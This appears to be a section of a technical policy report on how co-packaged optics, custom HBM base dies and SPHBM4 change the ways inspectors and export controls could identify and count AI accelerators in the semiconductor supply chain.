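Nvidia's optical engines use COUPE (Compact Universal Photonic Engine), a platform that TSMC introduced in 2024. According to TrendForce's *Silicon Photonics Race Intensifies as TSMC Targets 2026 COUPE Production* (2026), TSMC stacks the electronic die directly on the photonic die with SoIC, its hybrid bonding process. The photonic die contains the modulators, photodiodes and the waveguides that carry light between them.

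TSMC planned to qualify COUPE for small plug-in modules in 2025 and to build it into CoWoS packages in 2026. Switches come first, and processors are meant to follow. Because COUPE can be used in all three, a photonic wafer alone is poor evidence of what the finished product will be.

Ahmad and colleagues describe optical engines placed at different distances from the main chip, on the circuit board, the package substrate or the interposer. They expect the substrate version to be the most common for the next few years. Putting the engine on the interposer would allow many more connections along the edge of the chip, but they think this is still a few years away.

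Heat is one reason for the wait. At a 2026 packaging conference, Ahmad and colleagues from the chip designer Marvell reported that a processor at full load warms a nearby photonic die by less than 5 °C when the die sits on the substrate and by about 25 °C when it sits on a silicon interposer. Many optical engines use ring modulators, which need heaters and feedback circuits to cope with temperature changes. Marvell has an interest in stressing the problem because it uses a different modulator that it says copes better, but the difference between the two placements is large.

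Nvidia is working on the interposer version anyway. In *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers*, Rojas (2026) reports that the company showed a prototype called Optics-on-Interposer at a trade fair in San Francisco in October. It is meant for AI servers after 2028.

The engine's position also affects which firm handles it. A packaging house could attach an engine to the substrate after TSMC had joined the compute die to its HBM. If the engine sits on the interposer, the firm that places the HBM will probably place the engine too, and the packaging line would still be the best place to recognise an accelerator, as it was in 2023.

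### The first products are switches

NVIDIA (2025) announced two lines of optical switches in March 2025: Quantum-X for InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, and Spectrum-X for Ethernet. Quantum-X was expected later in 2025 and Spectrum-X in 2026, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia unveils silicon photonics networking switches to reduce data center power consumption*. Nvidia later moved Quantum-X to early 2026.

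By June 2026 the cloud company Lambda was running Quantum-X switches in production, according to the reference page *Spectrum-X Photonics*. Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches* reports that the switches connect more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* reports that Spectrum-X had reached full production by August. Its early users include CoreWeave, Microsoft and Oracle.

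Broadcom's optical switches come from a different supply chain. Its Tomahawk 5 package has eight optical engines, each running at 6.4 terabits per second, for a total of 51.2 terabits per second. Ahmad and colleagues report that Broadcom joins the dies with a different packaging method from COUPE and will move to COUPE in a later generation. Until then, an inspector who counted only COUPE engines would miss Broadcom's.

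The number of switches does give a rough idea of how many accelerators a network can serve. A Quantum-X switch has 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second. In the usual two-level design, half the ports of each lower switch go to GPUs and the other half go up to a second layer of switches. If each GPU uses one port and the network has no bottlenecks, the largest such network has:

- 144 lower switches × 72 GPUs = 10,368 GPUs
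- 144 lower + 72 upper switches = 216 switches

That is 48 GPUs per switch, which is consistent with Nvidia's statement that the design connects over 10,000 GPUs. A larger cluster may need a third level, which lowers the ratio to about 29 GPUs per switch. Splitting each port into several slower ones lets a bigger cluster stay at two levels. One Nvidia Spectrum-X switch, for example, can run with either 512 ports at 800 gigabits per second or 2,048 at 200. An estimate of the number of GPUs based only on how many switches a factory shipped could therefore be wrong by a factor of 1.7, even if every switch went to an AI data centre.

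Some switches will serve racks of CPUs or storage instead of accelerators. But a switch count could also include accelerators that an HBM count misses. *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026), a review of the company's March conference, describes a rack with 256 processors designed by the start-up Groq. These processors have no HBM and connect to Nvidia's GPUs through Spectrum-X switches.

### Optical engines for accelerators

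Several firms want to put optics inside the accelerator's package. The most detailed design comes from Ayar Labs, which makes photonic chips, and Alchip, which helps other companies design custom chips. Tom's Hardware's *Industry's first TSMC COUPE-based optical connectivity solution for next-gen AI chips displayed* describes the mockup they showed, a package with two compute dies of the maximum printable size, eight HBM stacks and eight optical engines. The design would give each accelerator up to 100 terabits per second of optical bandwidth, enough to connect hundreds of processors across several racks.

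In a second project, Ayar Labs and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek have sent finished COUPE designs to the factory, but the first chips for customers to evaluate are still to come, according to Photonics Online's *Ayar Labs And MediaTek Collaborate To Tape Out Portfolio Of Optical Engines*. Photonics Online's *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server* (2026) reports that Lightmatter, another start-up, showed a switch tray and an accelerator tray with co-packaged optics at an industry summit in October.

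Optics could become a marker of accelerators only if a company shipped an accelerator in volume with the optical engine inside its package. A trade-fair display would not be enough, nor would an optical switch, even one that connects many GPUs. Once such an accelerator shipped, the marker could be quite good, because fibre connectors are visible from the outside, unlike HBM or hybrid bonds. A package with both fibre connectors and HBM would very likely be an accelerator, since most switch chips have no HBM.

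An inspector could then convert a count of optical engines into a count of accelerators, as with HBM base dies. The Ayar Labs and Alchip design needs eight engines per accelerator, but other designs might need more or fewer.

Optics could also make HBM a less reliable marker of an accelerator. Alchip and Ayar Labs suggest using their optical engine to reach additional memory outside the package. An accelerator could in principle have less HBM in its package, or none, and use memory in a separate box instead. The engine's bandwidth is 100 terabits (12.5 terabytes) per second, about four times the H100's memory bandwidth and roughly half the MI455X's. If that figure counts both directions, the read bandwidth would be half as much.

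The memory maker would still sell the stacks, but the packager would no longer see all of them beside the processor. The US ceiling on total DRAM bandwidth might not cover this memory, because it exempts remote memory. The companies present the idea as a way to add memory, not to replace HBM, so any gap in the rules is only a possibility for now.

### Copper inside the rack

Nvidia's systems have two networks. One uses optical switches to join groups of GPUs across the data centre. The other, NVLink, still runs on copper and is much faster, which lets the GPUs within each group work almost as a single processor.

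Patel and colleagues summarise Nvidia's approach as copper where possible and optics where necessary. They list these systems for the Rubin and Rubin Ultra generations:

| System | GPUs | NVLink inside the rack | NVLink between racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and Rubin Ultra NVL72, in the current Oberon rack | 72 | Copper | None |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144, in the new Kyber rack | 144 | Copper | None |
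| Rubin Ultra NVL576, eight Oberon racks | 576 | Copper | Optical, probably co-packaged |

Nvidia was expected to build the NVL576 only in small numbers for testing. Even in that system, the optical engines would be on the NVLink switches, not in the GPU packages. An optical NVLink switch would still be a better sign of accelerators than an optical Ethernet switch, because NVLink switches are designed to connect them.

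This plan was more cautious than some early forecasts. In January 2025, Yang reported in *TSMC prioritizes COUPE tech, eyes silicon photonics lead* that analysts expected AMD to be the first to adopt COUPE and thought Rubin Ultra was likely to be the first Nvidia chip to use it. Nvidia's switches used COUPE before AMD or Rubin Ultra did.

#### Will the Kyber rack slip to 2028?

On 5 July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would be more than 12 months late and not ship until 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) attributes the delay to a circuit board that connects the GPUs to the NVLink switches. Trade analyses describe the board as a stack of 78 layers, nearly a square metre in area. Making the same connections with cables would take more than 20,000. SemiAnalysis also said that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap made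 of two Oberon racks back to back, because large customers disliked it.

Nvidia responded, "Our roadmap is intact," but did not say whether it meant the original schedule or a revised one. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) describes this as a denial and cites supply-chain sources in Taiwan who thought a delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's plans for its chips. A week later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin systems but did not address the Kyber rumour, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026).

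SemiAnalysis's account is more informative than Nvidia's one sentence because it names a part and gives a specific reason. But it is a single firm's report, and Nvidia knows its own schedule best. It is unclear from these statements whether Kyber will ship in 2027.

The NVL576 matters more for optics than this dispute does, because the links inside Kyber are copper. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a Chinese financial news article by 龙, quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that problems with co-packaged optics will probably delay the NVL576 or keep its volume low, and that Nvidia will make up for the missing systems by selling many more Oberon racks. If so, optical systems will be rare in 2027, and the extra accelerators will go into racks with copper NVLink.

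#### How common could the marker become?

The main arguments for copper are cost and reliability. A copper wire needs no laser, photonic die or fibre. Nvidia built a 576-GPU Blackwell prototype with plug-in optical modules, and Patel and colleagues report that the modules made such a system too expensive. They expect copper to remain inside Feynman-generation racks too, although Huang has said that the largest Feynman system would be "all CPO".

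Copper links only work over short distances, and faster signals shorten those distances further. Nvidia is also struggling to double the speed of each electrical lane again. The more GPUs a company wants to run as a single processor, the more it needs optical links. Demand for optics therefore depends on how large these groups of GPUs become, as well as on how many accelerators are sold.

Under the plans above, Nvidia's Rubin and Rubin Ultra GPUs will have no optical engines in their packages. Because Nvidia designs most AI chips, an inspector could not identify most accelerators by in-package optics until at least 2028, but could still identify them by their HBM.

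A firm could also avoid co-packaged optics without using much more power. A two-level network has three switch ports for every GPU, and a three-level network has five. At Nvidia's saving of 20 watts per port, going back to plug-in modules would add 60 to 100 watts per GPU, compared with the 700 watts an H100 alone can draw. A firm that wanted to hide its accelerators could easily accept that increase, but giving up HBM would be a far greater sacrifice.

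### New suppliers, and what they could count

Co-packaged optics require several production steps that accelerators did not need in 2023. StorageReview names the firms at each stage of Spectrum-X. Yang and TrendForce add some of the suppliers and toolmakers for COUPE.

| Supply-chain point | Firms | What they could count |
|---|---|---|
| Photonic wafers | TSMC; Samsung from 2027 | Photonic dies |
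| External lasers | Lumentum (laser chips), TFC Communication (modules), Coherent | Lasers and laser modules |
| Lens arrays | Himax | Arrays for COUPE engines |
| Fibre attachment | FOCI | Fibre array units, which line up fibres with the photonic die |
| Optical packaging and test | SPIL; Advantest makes test equipment | Working engines and packages |

**Photonic wafers.** TSMC knows which customer ordered each wafer, so it can separate Nvidia's switches from a module maker's order, which an outsider with only the wafer total could not do. A count at TSMC alone may also become incomplete as other foundries enter the field. Samsung plans to offer optical engines in 2027 and a complete co-packaged service in 2029, and Shilov (2026), in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) foundry roadmaps*, includes Intel and GlobalFoundries among the competitors.

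Like HBM base dies, the electronic die might leave a record under the US foundry rule. Broadcom's engine uses TSMC's 7 nm process and Marvell's test chip uses a 5 nm process, both advanced enough for the rule. If these electronic dies count as logic, foundries' quarterly reports would show which authorised designers buy them, but not what the buyers attach them to.

External laser modules are the most useful of the new parts for estimating the number of accelerators today, because they are separate products from an independent supplier. Each Quantum-X switch has 18 of them, one for every eight ports. With three to five switch ports per GPU, a million modules would suggest 1.6 to 2.7 million GPUs, before subtracting spares and switches for other uses. That range is too wide to enforce a cap, but it could expose a declaration that was wrong by a factor of three.

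Lasers may later become more specific to AI systems. Ahmad and colleagues expect the industry to use different light signals for the two kinds of network. For the links within a group of GPUs, Nvidia has proposed sending eight colours of light down one fibre, each carrying 32 gigabits per second, with a ninth carrying a clock signal. A laser maker could distinguish orders for this set of colours from orders for lasers used with ordinary network switches, and would have good reason to think the lasers were for AI systems.

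**Lens arrays.** Yang reports that Himax is the only supplier of lens arrays for the first two generations of COUPE, TSMC's optical engine, and that a second supplier is unlikely before the third. If each engine needs one array, Himax's sales would provide an independent check on TSMC's count of engines. However, Himax may not know whether the engines go into modules, switches or accelerators. The arrays are also small enough to stockpile.

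**Fibre attachment.** FOCI is likewise the only supplier of fibre array units for those generations, so its figures would be about as useful as Himax's. A Quantum-X switch has 144 connectors on the outside, one per port, but these are much less useful because similar connectors are common throughout data centres.

**Optical test.** A test line measures every engine, and its operator should know which product each engine is for. TSMC's director of packaging integration lists wafer-level testing, fibre attachment and package assembly among the main obstacles to higher volumes. As long as testing remains difficult, the number of test machines could help an inspector estimate how many engines a factory can produce. If optics moved into accelerators, the final test would create one record per accelerator, but the tester could already see the package's HBM, so the optics would add little to help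 recognise it.

The suppliers outside TSMC are therefore more useful for cross-checking declarations than for recognising accelerators. To pass this check, a false declaration about optical systems would have to match the records of a laser maker in one country and a lens maker in another.

### Fewer modules for outsiders to count

Manufacturers sell plug-in modules to many customers and ship them across borders as separate products, so customs officials and market researchers can count them without entering a chip factory. Nvidia says each Spectrum-X switch replaces 64 of these modules. TSMC makes the photonic dies for the optical engines used instead, and SPIL packages and tests the dies. The engines are already part of a package when they reach Foxconn, which assembles the switch.

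The modules were only ever a rough guide to the number of accelerators. Each fibre link has a module at each end, so if every link is optical and each module serves one port, a two-level network needs four modules per GPU and a three-level network needs six. Many modules also go into ordinary data centres. Still, the modules gave outsiders a figure that did not depend on TSMC or its packaging partners.

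The loss is only partial for now. Nvidia has demonstrated a Quantum-X switch connected to racks of GPUs that still use plug-in modules at their end. On the same assumptions, this leaves one module per GPU, whether the network has two levels or three. Counting the remaining modules could give a better estimate of the number of GPUs than the old total did, provided someone could separate them from modules sold for other servers. These modules would also disappear if the optical engine moved into the accelerator's package.

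Plug-in modules are also improving. Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling AI Data Centers with XPO Optics* (2026) presents a denser plug-in module, called XPO, as a way to build AI networks. If data-centre operators prefer modules they can replace themselves, fewer switches will need optical engines inside the package, and outsiders will be able to count modules for longer.

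## From August 2026: base dies designed by the accelerator's maker

The base die of a standard HBM4 stack fits any accelerator built to the JEDEC interface, so a count of these dies measures memory output better than accelerator output. A count of custom base dies could track accelerator output more closely, because a company designs them for particular accelerators and the finished stack works only with chips that have the matching link. But custom base dies also take memory circuits off the compute die, so a foundry could no longer see them there.

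The most important example is NVHBM, which Nvidia announced on 26 August 2026 as part of its NVLink Fusion programme. The programme lets other companies connect their own accelerators and CPUs to Nvidia's racks and NVLink network. Nvidia also plans to use NVHBM in its "future GPUs", but did not name any in the announcement.

### The controller moves under the memory

In a conventional design, the memory controller sits on the compute die and sends commands to the HBM stack over the standard bus. NVHBM moves the controller into the base die. When the processor needs data, the exchange goes roughly like this:

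1. The compute die sends a request over a narrow, fast link.
2. The controller in the base die turns the request into DRAM commands and schedules them.
3. The DRAM dies return the data through the vias, over a wide connection inside the stack.
4. The base die serialises the data, which means it sends the bits one after another over fewer, faster wires.

The standard bus is wide because two companies usually design its two ends. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) explains that JEDEC standardises the connection between the memory maker's die and the accelerator designer's die, which results in a very wide, slow interface. With the controller under the DRAM, the link to the processor no longer has to be a memory bus, and Nvidia can design both ends for speed.

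The chip designer Marvell had the idea first, and on 10 December 2024 it announced a custom HBM design that also serialised the link and moved HBM support circuits onto the base die (Marvell, 2024). It claimed the design would cut interface power by up to 70% and silicon area by up to 25%, making room for up to 33% more stacks. All three memory makers were working with it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Marvell develops custom HBM memory solutions*, the design would be outside the JEDEC standard, at least at first. Counterpoint Research considers Marvell's description more detailed than Nvidia's, but notes that Nvidia has a named customer and a rack system to connect the chips to.

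### Nvidia's figures

In its technical post, Nvidia compares NVHBM with HBM4E, the next version of the standard memory. It claims up to 67% less area for the PHY and its support circuits, up to 30% more bandwidth per stack and 15% less HBM power. Counterpoint Research objects that outsiders can check the basis of only the area claim, which follows from the number of pins. HBM4E is not shipping yet, and Nvidia has not disclosed which version of it was the baseline.

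By a rough calculation, the claims would require each data wire to carry about 50 gigabits per second, nearly four times as much as an HBM4E wire. This assumes that the area is proportional to the number of data wires, so a 67% reduction leaves about 680 of the standard 2,048. At 12.8 gigabits per second per wire, HBM4E delivers about 3,280 gigabytes per second, and the 680 wires would have to deliver 30% more, or about 4,260. That speed per wire is ambitious, but JEDEC's newest serial memory standard already allows up to 46 gigabits per second.

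The claim about the compute die is harder to follow. Nvidia gives the extra area for computing as up to 25% in one place and up to 30% in another. If all of it came from shrinking the HBM circuits on the die, those circuits would have to take up 27 to 31% of a standard compute die. Nvidia also counts the package space that the narrower link frees for a larger compute die. This does not help a die that is already as large as a lithography machine can print.

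The power saving is modest. Nvidia says it would make room for up to 15,000 more accelerators of 2,000 watts each in a one-gigawatt data centre, which is up to 3% more than the 500,000 it already holds. An accelerator designer that stayed with standard HBM to avoid Nvidia's supply chain would lose some performance, but far less than if it gave up HBM.

### Who designs, makes and buys the dies

Nvidia designs the controller, the interface and the link protocol, and Counterpoint Research expects the three big memory makers to build the memory to order. Nvidia wants one design that several suppliers can deliver. Industry sources cited by TrendForce see this as an attempt to take back control from memory makers such as SK hynix, because a company that designs its own base die can set the specifications and choose among suppliers.

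The announcement doesn't name a foundry. *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies* (Shaik, 2026) reports that Samsung agreed to Nvidia's request to use TSMC's 3 nm process. *Saját NVHBM memóriát fejleszt az NVIDIA* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) also gives 3 nm, and adds that Samsung is keeping its own fabs ready in case TSMC runs short of capacity. Samsung has good reason to want the work back, because its foundry business is losing money.

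*NVIDIA輝達NVHBM系列 2*, a commentary by 陳 (2026), describes these base dies as taking the same route between TSMC and SK hynix as those for standard HBM4. The main differences would therefore be who designs the die and the more advanced process used to make it.

Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design business, is the first company to work with NVHBM. Counterpoint Research names Annapurna's Trainium4 accelerator as the first product to use it. Nvidia's announcement mentions Trainium4 only as the first Trainium chip to support NVLink Fusion, and *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* (Amir, 2026) points out that Annapurna has not specified which chip will use NVHBM. Trainium4 is a reasonable guess, but Amazon could wait for a later generation.

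More users may follow. Five days after the announcement, MediaTek adopted NVLink Fusion and said it would offer the technology to the companies whose accelerators it helps design. According to Counterpoint Research, the deal included $3.5 billion from Nvidia.

#### Confirmed and reported suppliers

NVHBM is one of several base dies that the memory makers are planning, and much of the news about who will make them is unconfirmed. Micron has confirmed that TSMC will make its next base die, but Samsung's use of TSMC and SK hynix's interest in Intel have only been reported (Hsiao, 2026, *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*).

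*Samsung to use 2nm process for HBM5 base die* (Wang, 2026) describes a plan to use Samsung's own 2 nm process for the base die of HBM5, the generation after HBM4E. A Samsung vice president had already announced this plan, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026). Samsung is also building functions specific to Meta's in-house AI chips into a planned 2 nm base die, according to a report relayed in Design & Reuse's *Samsung Reportedly Developing Custom HBM4E for Meta, Plans 2nm Base Die Production*.

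| Memory maker | Stated by the company | Reported, not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | TSMC will make its next base die | Production in 2027 |
| SK hynix | TSMC is its partner for HBM4 base dies | 12 nm for standard HBM4E and 3 nm for premium versions; Intel as another foundry |
| Samsung | Its own 2 nm process for HBM5 | TSMC's 3 nm process for NVHBM; its own 2 nm process for Meta's HBM4E |

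The reports about Samsung look contradictory but concern different products. Samsung could buy dies from TSMC for Nvidia and still make Meta's dies itself.

Nvidia will probably switch to custom memory gradually. TrendForce expects it to use standard HBM4E with 12 nm base dies in the first half of 2027, and custom versions from the second half of 2027 through 2028. An inspector would have to track both kinds for a time.

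### What the wafers show

A foundry engineer can find twelve memory controllers and their PHYs on the H100's compute die, although the five-stack product does not use two of the controllers. A compute die built for NVHBM has no HBM controllers, and its memory interface takes up perhaps a third of the area. That interface is a fast link between dies, which many chips without HBM also use, so it is weaker evidence that the die belongs to an accelerator.

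Some evidence remains. An engineer who knew the layout of Nvidia's link could still recognise it, and could probably count one copy for each stack. If TSMC makes both the compute die and the base die, it has the designs for both ends of the link. Another foundry that made only Amazon's or MediaTek's compute die would have less to compare it with, but would still see a large die full of matrix circuits.

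The base die, however, becomes easier to identify. It has its own design, and the process node can also help. TrendForce cites a Korean report that SK hynix will use TSMC's 12 nm process for mainstream servers and 3 nm for Nvidia's flagship GPUs and Google's TPUs. If so, TSMC could separate most base dies for leading accelerators from the rest by production line. Industry sources do not expect the division to be this clear for every customer.

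When a base die is made for only one accelerator model, an inspector can also better estimate how many accelerators the dies will supply, because there is no need to guess what share goes into graphics cards or how many stacks an unknown product uses. For example, a wafer might hold 528 base dies of 120 square millimetres, of which 421 end up in working stacks after the same illustrative losses as for standard HBM4. If 10% of those are spares and none go into other products, 379 remain. With eight stacks per accelerator and a 5% loss in packaging, the wafer supplies about 45 accelerators.

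NVHBM only partly meets that condition. If Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's chips and those of MediaTek's customers all use the same base die, the wafer identifies only a group of accelerators with different numbers of stacks. The same 379 stacks would be enough for about 30 accelerators with twelve stacks each, instead of 45 with eight. The Meta design would be a much better marker if Meta uses it in only one chip.

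Custom stacks are also harder to misuse. Buyers in China have removed standard HBM from finished packages and can attach it to another processor that has a standard interface. A stack with Nvidia's private link would be of little use to them without a compute die with the matching interface. They could try to copy the link, but that would take far more work than designing for a published standard.

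### Who could connect a base die to an accelerator?

TSMC would know the design from the order and the masks it uses to print the wafers, but not necessarily which customer's accelerator a stack ended up in. The memory maker would know who bought the stack. The companies have not disclosed whether Amazon will buy NVHBM from the memory makers or through Nvidia, and if Nvidia resold the stacks, the memory maker might see only one large customer.

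Nvidia would then hold the most useful records, because it would know how much memory went into its own GPUs and how much went to each company using NVLink Fusion. For the first time, an accelerator designer could estimate its competitors' output from parts it had designed for them.

NVLink Fusion adds another part to count, the NVLink Fusion chiplet. According to Nvidia, this separate small die connects each custom accelerator to the NVLink network. If each accelerator needs a fixed number of chiplets, Nvidia's deliveries of the chiplet would provide a second estimate of the number of accelerators, one that does not depend on memory. StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* describes NVLink Fusion as joining all the accelerators in a rack, so the chiplet is unlikely to appear in unrelated products.

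Nvidia's records would not include accelerators designed with Broadcom, which Counterpoint Research describes as the only large design house left that does not work with NVLink Fusion. They would also not include any chip with standard HBM and its own network.

The US government might get less information about base dies than before. Under the foundry rule, foundries report quarterly on the chips that authorised designers buy, but not on those that approved designers such as Nvidia buy. The rule does not specify who counts as the designer when a memory maker orders a die that Nvidia designed. If Nvidia does, the reports would omit NVHBM base dies even if they covered SK hynix's standard ones.

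Packaging remains the best place to recognise the accelerator. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*, by an executive of the chip-link company Eliyan, explains that custom HBM still needs a silicon interposer or bridge, so the packager still joins a large compute die to several HBM stacks on a finely wired layer. The packager can count complete sets without understanding the link or knowing where the controller is.

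### HBM on an ordinary substrate

SPHBM4 (Standard Package High Bandwidth Memory), a standard JEDEC has now published, is a greater challenge to the packaging marker. It puts HBM4's DRAM on a different base die, and a packager can mount the stack on an organic substrate, the ordinary kind of small board under a packaged chip.

The base die makes this possible by reducing 2,048 data signals to 512. Each wire has to run four times as fast to carry the same data:

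512 wires × 32 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second

That equals the basic speed of HBM4. The standard allows 22.4 to 46 gigabits per second per wire, or about 1,430 to 2,940 gigabytes per second per stack. At the top speed, one stack would almost match the five stacks of an H100 combined.

With fewer wires, the solder bumps can be further apart. Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* gives a bump pitch of more than 90 micrometres and a distance of up to 20 millimetres between memory and processor. An organic substrate can handle both. The extra processing in the base die adds a few nanoseconds of delay, and the die probably costs more than a conventional one.

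Unlike NVHBM, SPHBM4 is a buffer between the processor and the DRAM, so the controller can stay on the compute die. The compute die's memory interface becomes narrower but follows a public standard, so a foundry engineer could learn to recognise it. The base die again fits any product built to the standard.

| Memory | Controller | Interposer or bridge | What the base-die wafer points to |
|---|---|---|---|
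| Standard HBM4 | Compute die | Needed | Any product with HBM4 |
| NVHBM | Base die | Needed | Nvidia's GPUs and NVLink Fusion customers' accelerators |
| Custom HBM4E for one customer | Base die, in early designs | Needed | That customer's accelerators |
| SPHBM4 | Compute die | Not needed | Any product with SPHBM4 |

Until now, accelerator designers could not use HBM without 2.5D packaging. With SPHBM4 they could, and they might lose as little as 10% of an HBM4E stack's bandwidth if memory makers reach the top speed. Tom's Hardware does not expect the first versions to reach that speed and thinks the fastest accelerators will stay with HBM4 and its successors.

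A designer could make up part of the difference by using more stacks. Electronic Design estimates that three SPHBM4 stacks fit along a 25-millimetre die edge that would hold two HBM stacks, because SPHBM4 does not have to sit right next to the processor. Eliyan sells technology for links between dies, so its executive has an interest in the idea, but the geometry is straightforward. Inspectors would then see more variation in the number of stacks per accelerator.

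More packaging houses could also assemble accelerators. Interposers are scarce, and an inspector can count them at the few firms that make them, whereas many kinds of chips use organic substrates. An accelerator with several compute dies might still need a silicon bridge to connect them, but one with a single compute die could be built without a bridge.

Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese companies might benefit most, since Chinese packaging houses do not offer anything like CoWoS. Memory would remain their main obstacle, because only Samsung, SK hynix and Micron can make HBM4 DRAM dies. The Chinese maker CXMT can barely make HBM2E, which is several generations older. A 46-gigabit PHY would also be hard for Chinese companies to design.

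#### SPHBM4 under the US definition

The US control on HBM clearly covers SPHBM4. If a stack has an area of 120 square millimetres, even the slowest version has a bandwidth density of about 12 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, compared with the BIS (2024) threshold of 2. That version would need a package of about 717 square millimetres, six times the area of the stack, to avoid exceeding the threshold.

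SPHBM4's base die also fits the rule's description of a control interface with a PHY. The transistor limits for packages with HBM should still apply, so dropping the interposer would not qualify a designer for the higher limits that begin in 2027. The US rules depend on the memory, not on how it connects to the processor, so they are more robust here than an inspection scheme based on interposers.

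### Computing in the base die

Moving the memory controller into the base die does not seem to exclude a stack from the US definition either. Scheduling reads and writes is part of controlling memory, and the DRAM still only stores data. At 4,260 gigabytes per second and 120 square millimetres, an NVHBM stack would have a bandwidth density of about 35 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, far above the threshold.

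The harder case is a base die that also does some of the accelerator's arithmetic. TweakTown's *The next-gen HBM chips will combine both GPU and HBM* relays a Korean report that Nvidia and Meta are talking to SK hynix and Samsung about putting GPU cores in the base die. The aim is to save time and energy by moving less data. TrendForce also sees Nvidia's custom design as a step towards putting parts of the GPU under the memory, but Nvidia's announcement mentions only the controller.

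There are physical reasons for caution about expecting GPU cores in the base die. The vias already take up much of the die. GPU cores also need a lot of power, and their heat would have to escape through or around the DRAM above them. Rißka's *HBM der Zukunft* reports that all three memory makers presented more capable base dies at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, but such dies need not contain GPU cores.

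If such a die reached production, its wafer would be one of the clearest signs of an accelerator, because the foundry would again see HBM circuits and matrix arithmetic on the same piece of silicon, as it could with the H100. The memory maker would also learn more, because it would be assembling part of the processor.

Export controls would be harder to apply. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* explains that the United States can control HBM separately because manufacturers make it apart from the GPU and join the two at packaging. A stack that also computes no longer fits neatly into either category. The rule excludes packages whose "dominant function" is processing, but it does not specify how to measure dominance.

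Suppose a quarter of a 120-square-millimetre base die did matrix arithmetic, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 20 per square millimetre, about the H100's average. The stack would have a TPP of 600. What happens next depends on how the exporter classifies it:

- As HBM, it needs a licence for China because of its bandwidth.
- As a processor, it is far below the lowest performance threshold of 1,600 and could escape both controls.

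Eight of these stacks would have a combined TPP of 4,800, the main threshold, even without a compute die. A finished package would therefore be controlled, but a seller could treat each stack as its own processor and try to ship the stacks separately to a Chinese packager.

The first reading seems better because three quarters of the base die and all the DRAM above it would still serve as memory, and BIS wrote the control to stop China from buying HBM to build its own accelerators. But the argument weakens as designers move more arithmetic into the stack, which at some point becomes a processor with memory on top, like the fullest version of Qualcomm's HBC.

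Exporters must identify HBM as 3A090.c on the commercial invoice, which makes these shipments easy for customs officials to find. The invoice for a stack sold as an uncontrolled processor would not include that label. BIS could avoid the problem by stating that a stack remains HBM until its processing performance reaches a set level, or by applying both tests to every stack that computes.

The transistor limits have the opposite effect. Nobody has settled whether base dies count towards a package's total. If they do, and a 3 nm process fits 200 million transistors on a square millimetre, each 120-square-millimetre base die adds 24 billion. Two would exceed the basic limit of 30 billion by themselves, so counting base dies would put nearly every package with more than one stack of 3 nm custom memory over it.

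### Nvidia's Feynman

Feynman, Nvidia's GPU generation planned for 2028, is the first for which the company has announced stacked compute dies, custom HBM and co-packaged optics together. Heise's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed the stacked GPU dies in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* quotes Huang as promising both copper and co-packaged optical versions of the NVLink network.

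Much of the rest comes from analysts and the trade press:

| Feature | What Nvidia has stated | What others infer or report |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked dies | GPU dies on top of one another | Hybrid bonding and TSMC's A16 process, a generation after 2 nm |
| Memory | Custom HBM | NVHBM with a 3 nm base die |
| Optics | Copper and co-packaged optical NVLink | Optical engines on the switches, with copper between GPU and switch |
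| Packaging | Nothing specific | A share of the work for Intel |

The link between Feynman and NVHBM is plausible but unconfirmed. Nvidia has said that Feynman will have custom HBM and that "future GPUs" will share NVHBM's technology, but not that Feynman is one of those GPUs. HardverFokusz.hu links Feynman to NVHBM. Tom's Hardware guessed in the spring, before NVHBM had a name, that Feynman would use a custom form of HBM4E.

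Tom's Hardware also expects Feynman to have more than a terabyte of HBM per package. With stacks of 64 gigabytes, the most that HBM4E allows, that means at least 16 stacks. A wafer of 528 base dies would then supply at most 33 GPUs, so anyone who still assumed eight stacks per GPU would count at least twice as many as Nvidia could build.

The GPU package may contain no optics to identify it by. Despite Huang's "all CPO" remark, Patel and colleagues expect the largest Feynman system, with 1,152 GPUs in eight racks, to use optics only between racks. They warn that a plan so far ahead may change. If they are right, an inspector would find optical engines at switch makers and would still have to recognise the GPUs by their memory.

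Stacking the GPU dies would make Feynman harder for a foundry to recognise than Nvidia's earlier chips. The foundry could no longer rely on finding a large die with an HBM interface, because the interface might be on a lower die and the memory controllers inside the memory. As with AMD's MI300X, an outside packaging house would need the bonding firm's records to know how many logic dies were in each block.

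It is also uncertain who will package Feynman. *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Intel is set to win advanced packaging and some wafer work for it. If this is right, TSMC could no longer compare all the dies it makes with the packages it fills. Intel would count the accelerators it packages, so an inspector would need both companies' records to get a total.

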